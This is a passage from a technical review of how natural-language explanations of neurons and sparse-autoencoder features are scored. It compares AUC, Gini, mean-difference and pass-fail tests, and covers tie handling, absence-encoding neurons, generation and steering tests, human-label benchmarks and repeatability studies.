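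| Cutoff | Related texts at or above it | Unrelated texts at or above it | Precision | Gain in recall | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.75. When half the texts are related, the score expected by chance is about 0.5. Puri and colleagues use average precision for a different score, purity, which they compute on existing texts that a judge has rated.

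### Pass or fail

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest rule. A helper model writes five related and five neutral sentences, and the explanation passes if the related sentences have the higher average response. The invented explanation passes because its related sentences average 3 and its neutral sentences average 1. The rule ignores the size of the difference, so averages of 3.01 and 3.00 would also pass.

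One pass is therefore weak evidence, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the share of explanations that pass across thousands of features and neurons, and random errors largely cancel in that share. The harder problem is that the baseline pass rate for meaningless explanations depends on how often the feature or neuron is active. If a neuron responds to everything to some degree, a meaningless explanation will pass about half the time. For a sparse feature, both averages are often 0, and the explanation fails because a tie does not count as a pass. A meaningless explanation passes about 20% of the time if the feature is active on 5% of sentences, whatever they are about, and 5% of the time if it is active on 1%.

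This matters when comparing neurons with SAE features. A model wrote descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the words each neuron promotes, and 71% of these descriptions passed the test, about 21 percentage points above chance. The same pass rate for a set of very sparse features would be much stronger evidence.

### How one unusual response changes each score

The next table gives every score for the original responses and for two altered versions. One changes the related response of 5 to 50, and the other changes the unrelated response of 4 to 40. The corpus standard deviation stays at 2.

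| Score | Original | Related 5 becomes 50 | Unrelated 4 becomes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2 | 11 | −5.2 |
| Mean difference in corpus units | 1.0 | 5.5 | −2.6 |
| Mean difference divided by the unrelated standard deviation | 1.15 | 6.35 | −0.29 |
| AUC, ties count as half | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| AUC, ties count for nothing | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gini, ties count as half | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
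| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Related mean above unrelated mean | pass | pass | fail |

One extreme response can multiply the mean difference or reverse its sign, turning a pass into a fail. AUC barely changes when the response to an unrelated text rises from 4 to 40, because that text then ranks above only one more related text and breaks one tie. Average precision falls a little further than AUC because the unrelated text is now at the top of the ranking.

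Ignoring size also has a drawback. AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once every related text gets a stronger response than every unrelated one. A component that always returned 3.1 on texts about disbelief and 3.0 on texts about gardening would have an AUC of 1, even though the mean difference is only 0.1.

The two kinds of score can also rank explanation methods differently. *CoSy* compares INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, two methods for explaining neurons in image models, on six models. In three of them, INVERT has the higher average AUC but CLIP-Dissect the higher normalised mean difference. The gaps are small. In one model, for example, INVERT has an AUC of 0.96 and a mean difference of 4.62, while CLIP-Dissect has 0.95 and 4.98. INVERT also chooses its explanations by AUC, which gives it an advantage on that score.

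### Ties in sparse features

The rule for ties can determine most of a sparse feature's score, because the feature returns exactly 0 for most inputs. Ties hardly matter for a neuron that returns a slightly different number for every input.

Suppose a feature is inactive on every unrelated text and active on a share p of the related ones. If ties count as half, the Gini coefficient is p. If ties count for nothing, AUC is p and the Gini coefficient is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below a half. Taking the absolute value then gives a high score to a feature that is active on almost none of the related texts.

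| Share of related texts that activate the feature | Gini, ties count as half | Absolute Gini, ties count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The formula printed in Puri et al. combines an absolute value with a strict inequality, which gives ties no credit. Taken literally, it gives a perfect score to a feature that never activates, whatever the explanation. It also gives a perfect score to a working feature if none of the helper model's texts activate it, which is the failure that clarity should detect.

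The published clarity scores may still be correct despite the printed formula, because software may handle ties differently, and many standard routines for AUC count them as half. The formula also uses notation loosely, dividing by a symbol that normally means the number of non-zero entries. With the invented responses, that reading would give 3.25, which is impossible for a Gini coefficient, so the symbol must stand for the number of texts in each set.

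The rule for ties can also affect whether a feature gets a steering test. Puri and colleagues run that test only on features that score at least 0.5 on both clarity and a second measure. The invented feature would meet the clarity requirement with a Gini of 0.52 but not with 0.36, its value when ties count for nothing.

*CoSy* also uses the strict inequality, but without an absolute value, so the error can only lower the score. A feature that is active on half the related texts and no unrelated ones would get an AUC of 0.5, the usual value for chance. In *CoSy*'s experiments, the response is an average over many positions in an image, so exact ties should be uncommon.

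### Components that respond to an absence

So far, an explanation has counted as good if its related inputs produce stronger responses, but a component may respond less when a concept is present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation.

The simplest trained example is a small network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Every image also has 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. One of the network's two outputs is positive when there is no green pixel and negative when there is one. The network's weights make red and blue pixels raise this output and a green pixel lower it by more.

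Suppose a researcher tests this output against the explanation "green pixels". The related images get the weaker responses, so AUC is close to 0 and the signed Gini coefficient is close to −1, with an absolute value close to 1. If the explanation means that green pixels produce a strong response, it is false, and the negative score is correct. If it means only that the output depends on green pixels, it is true, and the absolute score is correct. The absolute score does not distinguish these two meanings, so a reader who sees only that score may get the direction wrong.

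Puri and colleagues take the absolute value because, they point out, most tests ignore neurons that encode a concept through negative activations. A signed score can handle these neurons too if the explanation states the direction. For "no green pixels", the researcher swaps the two sets of images. The swap changes only the sign of the Gini coefficient if ties count as half, but it can also change the size if ties count for nothing. Swapping the two sets of invented responses changes the strict Gini from 0.36 to −0.68, so the absolute score would be higher for the explanation that has the direction wrong.

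#### How common are absences?

Hesse and colleagues looked for the same effect in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images with the strongest responses and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the eight that had produced the channel's weakest responses. In VGG-19, the average response was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a weakest-response patch. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50.

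The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences. That follows from their definition, but it is easy to meet, because a channel that adds up its inputs with some negative weights will usually have some pattern that lowers its response. The counts don't show that an absence is the best short explanation of most channels.

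A further experiment suggests that a neuron's weakest responses play a smaller role in the model's decisions. Pasting eight weakest-response patches along an image's border changed ResNet-50's classification in 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But the weakest-response patches also contain objects that activate other neurons. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the classification changed in 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

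#### Presence and absence in the same channel

Many channels seem to combine the two. One ResNet-50 channel responds to features of Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern, in which the suppressing concept comes from a class easily confused with the preferred one. They illustrate it with three channels, and for each group of patches shown, they hand-picked three of eight candidates so that the group showed a single concept.

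This affects the choice of unrelated inputs. Suppose such a channel averages 3 on Border Collies, 1 on random pictures and −1 on Leonbergers. The mean difference for the explanation "Border Collies" is 2 if the unrelated inputs are random pictures and 4 if they are Leonbergers. Near misses usually make a test harder, but here they raise the score. The larger difference is real, but half of it comes from Leonbergers suppressing the channel, which the explanation does not mention.

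The result also depends on whether the researcher measures the response before or after ReLU, a function in many networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. After ReLU, the channel's average response to Leonbergers can't be below 0, and a picture that strongly suppresses the channel may give the same value as one that merely fails to activate it. Hesse and colleagues therefore use the values before ReLU to search for patterns that suppress a channel.

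SAE features produced with a ReLU have no negative activations, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note. If such a feature is sparse, taking the absolute value of the score makes almost no difference. For example, if the feature is active on 0.1% of unrelated texts and ties count as half, the Gini coefficient can't fall below −0.001, even when none of the related texts activate the feature.

Taking the absolute value of the score also makes noise look like success. With five texts of each kind and no ties, a meaningless explanation has an average signed Gini of 0, because positive and negative errors cancel, but an average absolute Gini of about 0.3. The absolute average falls to about 0.05 with 100 related texts and a very large unrelated set, so the problem mainly affects small tests.

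### Choosing a score

For a dense neuron, which responds to nearly every input, signed AUC and the mean difference in corpus units work well together. AUC limits the influence of outliers, and the mean difference shows whether a consistent effect is large enough to matter. AUC uses only the order of the responses, but this loses little information. If the responses follow a bell curve, a large test based on order needs only about 5% more inputs to match one based on means. The researcher should also record responses before any ReLU, so that suppression stays visible.

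For a sparse feature, AUC measures little more than how often the related texts activate it. If the feature is inactive on all unrelated texts and ties count as half, AUC is 0.5 + p/2, where p is the share of related texts that activate the feature. It is clearer to report p, along with the share of unrelated texts that activate the feature. These shares ignore how strong the responses are, so it also helps to report the average response as a fraction of the feature's highest known response. Dividing by the standard deviation of the responses to a small unrelated set is a poor choice because that standard deviation will often be 0.

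No formula can make up for the lack of data in a small test of either kind of component. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten invented responses "related" and the rest "unrelated". In 22 of them, or about 9%, the mean difference is at least as large as the observed 2. The pass-or-fail rule gives a pass in 114, or 45%. Even a perfect AUC can occur by chance. With five texts of each kind and no ties, a meaningless explanation gets one in 252 tests on average, or about 400 times in a study of 100,000 features. With ten of each kind, the chance is about one in 185,000.

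One advantage of small tests is that the researcher can publish every response. Readers can then compute any of these scores, check how ties affect the result and see whether it depends on a single text.

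## Checking the score against known answers

Researchers need evidence that a contrastive score works on components they already understand before using it on others. True explanations should score high and false ones low, even those that are nearly right. The score should rank explanations in the same order as independent evidence, such as human judgement. Repeating the test with newly generated inputs should give about the same result.

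SASC's artificial components had known explanations, but each responded to a single idea, far more cleanly than many real neurons do. Image classifiers provide known answers in real networks because each output neuron stands for a named class, such as "coffee mug".

### Drawing the explanation

*CoSy* is a generation test for image models. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, generates 50 images of what the explanation describes. The unrelated inputs are a control set of natural photographs from the classifier's dataset, spread across its classes. *CoSy* compares the neuron's responses to the two sets using AUC and the normalised mean difference.

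One set of pictures is generated and the other is natural, so a neuron that responds to some oddity of generated pictures would make every explanation look good. The researchers therefore generated 50 pictures for each of 50 random ImageNet classes and measured how closely they resembled photographs of the same class, using vectors from the model CLIP. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the class name, and 0.64 for "a painting of". It is hard to tell how good 0.72 is, because the published tables don't include the similarity between two photographs of the same class.

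The generated pictures resembled one another more than they resembled photographs. Their average similarity to one another was 0.89 with the close-up prompt and 0.84 with the plainer "photo of" prompt. Fifty similar pictures, such as close-ups of nearly the same mug, test an explanation less thoroughly than fifty varied photographs would.

Next, the researchers ran generated and natural pictures of the same class through four classifiers and recorded the response of the output neuron for that class. The typical response to generated pictures was slightly stronger in all four, but the two sets of responses overlapped heavily. The difference may arise because generated pictures show more typical examples of a class than most photographs do.

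### True labels against random labels

The most important check compares true explanations with false ones. For 50 output neurons in each classifier, the researchers scored the neuron's real class name and a randomly chosen one. In ResNet18, true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and a normalised mean difference of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random labels. In the other three classifiers, the average AUC was 0.99 for true labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The random labels' averages are close to 0.5, which also suggests that output neurons do not activate on pictures merely because they are generated.

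Individual random labels, however, often scored far from 0.5. Their standard deviation in ResNet18 was 0.21, while chance alone would produce about 0.04 with 50 independent pictures and a large control set. Most of the spread probably comes from neurons that respond in a consistent way, either strongly or weakly, to a whole class other than their own. For example, a neuron for one breed of dog might respond to another breed. A score of 0.68 is only one standard deviation above the average for a random label, so it would be weak evidence for an explanation of an unknown neuron.

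The researchers also repeated the test with ten random seeds for the image generator, on six output neurons with their true labels. The average AUC was 0.998, and the standard deviation across seeds was below 0.001. Scores this close to the maximum have little room to vary, so an explanation that scores around 0.7 could be much less stable.

Output neurons are also easier to explain than other neurons. Training pushes each one to respond to a single named class, and an image generator can draw most of these classes. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to a texture that has no name. A low score for a hidden neuron could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it covers only part of the neuron's behaviour, or that the generator could not draw what it describes.

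### Ranking explanation methods

Hidden layers have no known answers, so *CoSy* compares methods of writing explanations for them. MILAN uses a trained captioning model to describe the image regions that activate a neuron. CLIP-Dissect picks the concept from a list that best matches the neuron's top images according to CLIP. INVERT picks the dataset label with the highest AUC on existing images. The table gives the average AUC over 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each model.

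| Model | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN scores lowest in every model, by margins too large to be sampling error. But some of its explanations were "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so its low scores reflect both poor explanations and the limits of the test. Differences of 0.03 or less between the other two methods are within the error expected from 50 neurons.

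A fourth method, FALCON, scored about as well as random guessing on several layers of ResNet18. FALCON normally explains only the neurons it can explain with confidence, and there were only 27 of these in the three layers where it ran. The researchers removed this restriction to get a random sample, which could have been unfair to FALCON, but it also scored below INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on those 27 neurons.

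Every method scored lower in the early layers of ResNet18, and the drop was clearer in the mean difference than in AUC. Early neurons in image models tend to detect simple patterns, but the methods often labelled them as complex objects. Bad explanations therefore probably caused some of the drop, and the generator's difficulty with abstract patterns could account for the rest.

SASC showed the opposite trend in the language model BERT, where scores fell towards the later layers. Both trends may arise because the generator produces some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Early layers of a language model often respond to particular words, which are easy for a helper model to write, and late layers of an image classifier respond to objects, which are easy for an image generator to draw. If this is the cause, comparing layers partly measures how well the generator handles each kind of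 pattern.

### Explanations that are slightly wrong

A random label is usually a very bad explanation, but real mistakes are often closer to the truth, like "dogs" for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity checks for errors of this kind. Both start with a correct explanation and a dataset in which every input is labelled by whether the explanation applies. Each check then changes the labels, which should lower the score if the measure is sound. The missing-labels check removes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels check adds random positive labels until there are twice as many as before, which makes it too broad.

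The researchers applied the checks to 18 measures, using real components from image and language models and simulated components that match their explanations perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of components in every version of the checks.

An example shows why many measures fail. Suppose a component returns 1 on 100 of 100,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, and the correct explanation covers exactly those 100. That explanation scores 1 on every measure in the table. The narrow explanation covers 50 of the 100 inputs, and the broad one covers all 100 plus another 100 on which the component returns 0. Precision and recall have the same meaning as in the pets example.

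| Measure | Too narrow | Too broad | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | fails missing labels |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | fails extra labels |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | fails both |
| AUC, as generation tests compute it | 0.9997 | 0.75 | fails missing labels |
| Mean difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | fails missing labels |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | passes |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |
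| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | passes |

Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the component, divided by the number that do at least one. Cosine similarity also passed, as did a version of average precision that uses the explanation to predict which inputs activate the component. The reverse version, which ranks inputs by the component's response, was borderline. It failed only in simulations where half of all inputs activated the component.

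Both scores in *CoSy* fail the missing-labels check. On real components, both scores fell for over 99% of explanations that were too broad. But for explanations that were too narrow, the AUC fell for only 53% and the mean difference for only 60%, because a large unrelated set dilutes the inputs that the explanation missed.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that this insensitivity is useful when nobody has labelled the control set, because a few stray examples of the concept barely change the score. But when the explanation is "dogs", the score can't distinguish dogs that the researcher failed to label from cats that the explanation failed to cover. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these scores alone.

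Their preferred remedy is to combine two tests, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does. One test uses generated inputs to measure precision, the other uses existing inputs labelled by a model to measure recall, and F1 combines the two. Another option is to have a model label every input, including the control set, and then use a measure such as correlation.

In practice, an explanation that is too broad usually adds a related group, such as all animals, rather than random labels. When the researchers replaced the random extra labels with broader categories like this, the results hardly changed.

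The earlier test checked how well measures rank correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88, the AUC used in generation tests scored 0.76, and the mean difference scored 0.70. The 0.70 may be slightly unfair to SASC and *CoSy*, because the formula for the mean difference does not divide by the spread of the responses. A neuron with large responses can therefore get a higher score for a wrong explanation than a neuron with small responses gets for a right one.

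### Human labels as a benchmark

Human judgement is the obvious source of independent evidence for hidden neurons. Earlier studies usually asked people whether an explanation fitted the images that activated a neuron most, which measures recall and favours explanations that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used crowdsourced labels to estimate the correlation between an explanation and a neuron's responses to all images. A worker saw an explanation and 15 images and selected the images that the explanation fitted.

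The study covered five explanation methods and 100 neurons in each of two models, or 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. Two workers labelled each of 90 images per pair, and the labelling cost $720 in total. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the weighted sampling and error correction described earlier.

Besides INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, the study included Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which are built on language models, and a one-concept version of Linear Explanations, which fits a description to a neuron's whole range of responses. The table compares average correlations based on human labels with those based on labels from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text.

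| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods was stable, which supports automatic scoring with SigLIP. In ViT-B/16 the order is the same whether SigLIP or people supply the labels, but in ResNet-50 Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place with SigLIP's labels to second with people's.

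The lead of Linear Explanations is also less certain than it looks. This version of the method uses SigLIP's labels to choose its explanations, so scoring with SigLIP favours it. With human labels, its lead over the runner-up is only slightly more than one standard error in each model, if the errors are independent. Its lead is larger when the researchers combine human labels with SigLIP's predictions for scoring, but using SigLIP again gives it some of the same advantage.

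These results partly support the ranking in *CoSy*. MILAN did so badly in the automatic scoring that the researchers left it out of the human study, which fits its low AUC. The order of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect is less clear. In ViT-B/16, INVERT has the higher AUC, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher correlation with human labels. The two studies used different sets of neurons in that model, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

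The difference in the size of the scores is more striking. On the same layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect has an average AUC of 0.95 in *CoSy* and an average correlation of 0.15 with human labels. Workers' errors lower the correlation somewhat, but the rarity of most concepts lowers it more. In the earlier disbelief example, the AUC was 0.93 but the correlation was only 0.12 when one text in 1,000 was related. A high AUC can therefore be correct even when the explanation accounts for very little of what the neuron does.

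### Repeating the measurement

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published a study of whether explanation scores are repeatable. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. None of these is a generation test, so the results apply to generation tests only by analogy.

They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of active examples, the model that writes explanations, or the wording of an explanation. Separately, they compared three SAE architectures for each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then estimated how much each source contributed to score variation.

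The four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation than the architecture did, for every score in both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% and the architecture for under 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. A new random draw also changed the list of top-scoring features almost completely for every score except fuzzing.

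This undermines any claim about a single feature based on one draw. Averages over many features are steadier, but changing the corpus can still shift them. Mean simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, while mean detection scores ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in feature behaviour, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But rankings were also unstable between two corpora of general web text, and specialised features cannot easily explain that instability.

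The study was limited to one judge, one layer per model and between 100 and 267 features per condition, and the researchers call their variance estimates approximate. They tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they are right. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reports a similar problem with SAEBench. He thinks two of its measures should not be used at all, and he finds that the others vary more between random seeds than researchers assume.

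The analogy with generation tests is strongest for small sets of inputs, because a helper model that writes five new texts introduces random variation much as a new draw of examples does. It is weaker for wording. Rephrasing an explanation had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but a generation test uses the explanation as the prompt, so new wording can change every related input. SASC, for example, gave very different scores to the two BERT explanations that both amounted to "leaving".

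A direct study would generate new inputs several times for each of a few hundred explanations, then compare how much scores vary within explanations with how much they vary between them. It could use the two thresholds van der Ben and colleagues suggest. Lasting differences should account for at least 0.5 of the variation, and lists of top features should overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict.

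### High scores for nearly random features

Even a repeatable score can mislead researchers who treat it as evidence of something it doesn't measure. Many studies use explanation scores to judge whether an SAE has found meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this use of the scores by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. If high scores showed that an SAE had learned the model's own features, these restricted SAEs should have scored much lower.

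In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90 for accuracy on a detection test. GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 random features from up to 15 top excerpts, then used the description to tell 50 active excerpts from 50 inactive ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The inactive excerpts were chosen at random, which makes the test fairly easy.

The near-match comes from SAEs that were only partly random. Their decoder directions started at random values and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point during training. They could still learn, because a direction at this limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. That is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

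These SAEs still had a trained encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature. An explanation of a feature describes those texts, so it can be accurate even if the decoder direction is nearly random. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features in one type of SAE scored above 0.7, so the explanation score does detect some kinds of randomness.

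The result shows that an accurate explanation of when a feature is active is poor evidence that the language model uses that feature. It does not show that the explanations were wrong or that trained SAEs are useless. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Their experiments with synthetic data, where the true features are known, support this distinction. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions and trained four types of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

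The comparison with frozen SAEs used a prediction test, so it is only indirect evidence about generation tests. A generation test might separate the trained and restricted SAEs better, because new texts could expose features that respond to only a few accidental examples of a theme. But it would still measure which inputs activate a feature, so if a nearly random direction responded reliably to texts about deadlines, the explanation "deadlines" should score high in either kind of test.

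## What triggers a component and what the component does

A generation test shows which inputs trigger a component, but not how the component affects what the model writes next. The inputs and the effect can involve different concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes words about war. They conclude that it brings the idea of war into business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

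The explanation "business competition" should score well in a generation test of this feature, because a helper model would write the kind of sentence that triggers it. But using that explanation to steer the model towards business would make it talk about war. "War" describes the effect better, but a helper model given that explanation might write about medieval sieges, which may not activate the feature.

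### Explained neurons in GPT-2 XL

An early study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the explanations GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's project correctly describe what triggers a neuron and what the neuron does. It treats each explanation as claiming first that the neuron encodes a concept, so it is active on all and only the text that fits the concept. The second claim is that the model uses the neuron, so changing its activation changes answers that depend on the concept.

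To test the first claim, the researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also searched a corpus for text that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the explanation. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the faulty ones.

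Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the words that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated it did not fit. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. F1 averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. Its correlation with the simulation score was −0.1, but all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

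Testing a claim about what a component does requires an intervention. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records a neuron's activation, and inserts that value while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

The researchers built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which feature in about 80,000 of the explanations. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so they intervened on groups. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to it and changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. These groups were about as effective at changing the answer as random groups of the same size. The exception was neurons explained as responding to numbers,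 which did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words.

Neurons that tracked the concept had strong effects, and in the first layer the best 20% accounted for 80% of the total effect. Measuring what triggered a neuron therefore did help to predict its effects. The explained neurons probably failed in large part because their explanations were wrong about the triggers, and the researchers call the failure unsurprising given the error rates. The tracking neurons had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose them using the test inputs. The experiment is strong evidence against these explanations, but weaker evidence that an accurate account of triggers is little help in predicting effects.

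### Giving each description two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a generation test and a steering test on each description. The generation test is the pass-or-fail test described earlier, for which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five activating and five neutral sentences. They prompted Gemini to write literal examples that use the description's own words, and neutral sentences unrelated to the description. The response to a sentence is the highest activation at any token.

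In the steering test, the researchers hold the feature at a fixed value at every token while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They use four values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 continuations of up to 25 tokens. They do the same with two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and the three sets of continuations and picks the set that fits. The description passes if that set came from the feature it describes, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

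The push has to be strong enough to visibly change the text without ruining it, so the researchers chose strengths that shifted the model's next-token probabilities by fixed amounts. They measured the shift by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and used targets of 0.25 and 0.5. With a target of 1, a feature for purchasing made the model write little except "purchase".

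One published set of texts belongs to a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive values, the model wrote about an epidemic of flies in a restaurant and an invasion of worms in a barn. The texts with negative values don't show the theme. If this is typical, half the texts are of little help to the judge, which may be one reason the researchers call the test fairly noisy. The judge, GPT-4o mini, seems adequate, since it outperformed three graduate students who did the same task for 100 features.

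### Results by method and model

The study compares descriptions based on three kinds of evidence:

- **Activating text.** The explainer model summarises the text that activates the feature most strongly, as in the standard method.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The researchers compute w = W_U · LayerNorm(v), where v is the feature's direction and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. The explainer summarises the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest.
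- **Token change.** The researchers amplify the feature on 32 random excerpts and record how the score of every token changes. The explainer summarises the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

Two other methods combine all three. One gives the explainer all the raw evidence, and the other joins the three finished descriptions. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test in three sets of SAE features. Some of these SAEs read the output of the model's MLP layers, and others read the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to.

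| Evidence for the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: generation / steering | GPT-2 small, residual: generation / steering | GPT-2 small, MLP: generation / steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| Token change | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
| All three, raw evidence | 63 / 52 | 60 / 47 | 50 / 37 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39 / 56 | 42 / 47 | 24 / 37 |

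Activating text is far better than either output-based method in the generation test. The output-based methods should do better in the steering test, and they do in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where 57% of descriptions from vocabulary projection and 55% from token change passed, compared with 49% from activating text. But most of the differences in the table are within the margin of error, which is 2 to 3 points for each figure, and activating text is slightly ahead in GPT-2's residual stream. The evidence that a description of triggers misses the effect is therefore strong for Gemma but weak for GPT-2.

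The steering figures also overstate how often the judge recognised the right set, because guessing alone gives a pass rate of 33%. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, a pass rate of 57% means that it recognised about 35% of the sets, and 49% means about 24%. For GPT-2's MLP features, the descriptions from activating text did no better than guessing. No method did much better, so the main problem may be that steering one of these features barely changes the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this explanation for MLP features generally, because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

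Combining the raw evidence improved the generation scores, by up to 16 points in GPT-2's residual stream. Knowing a feature's effects may help an explainer identify its triggers. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description simply gives the helper model more chances to include an activating token. They make this more likely by prompting the model to use the description's own words, and one activating token is enough to give a sentence a high response.

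The researchers also compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma features, one from activating text and one from vocabulary projection. They used only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the vocabulary projection description was more general, and for another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Agreement is probably lower for features with a description that fails one of the tests.

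A feature's effects can also help find its triggers. The researchers tested 1,850 Gemma features that had seemed never to activate, using prompts built from the features' output descriptions and the tokens they promote. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. This proves that the activated features can activate, but not that they respond to a coherent concept in ordinary text.

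### Why neurons and sparse features have different pass rates

The study also tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 86% of the descriptions based on activating text passed the generation test, compared with 56% for SAE features from the MLP layers of the base model. This gap doesn't show that neurons are that much easier to describe, though that is an inference from the pass rule rather than a measured result.

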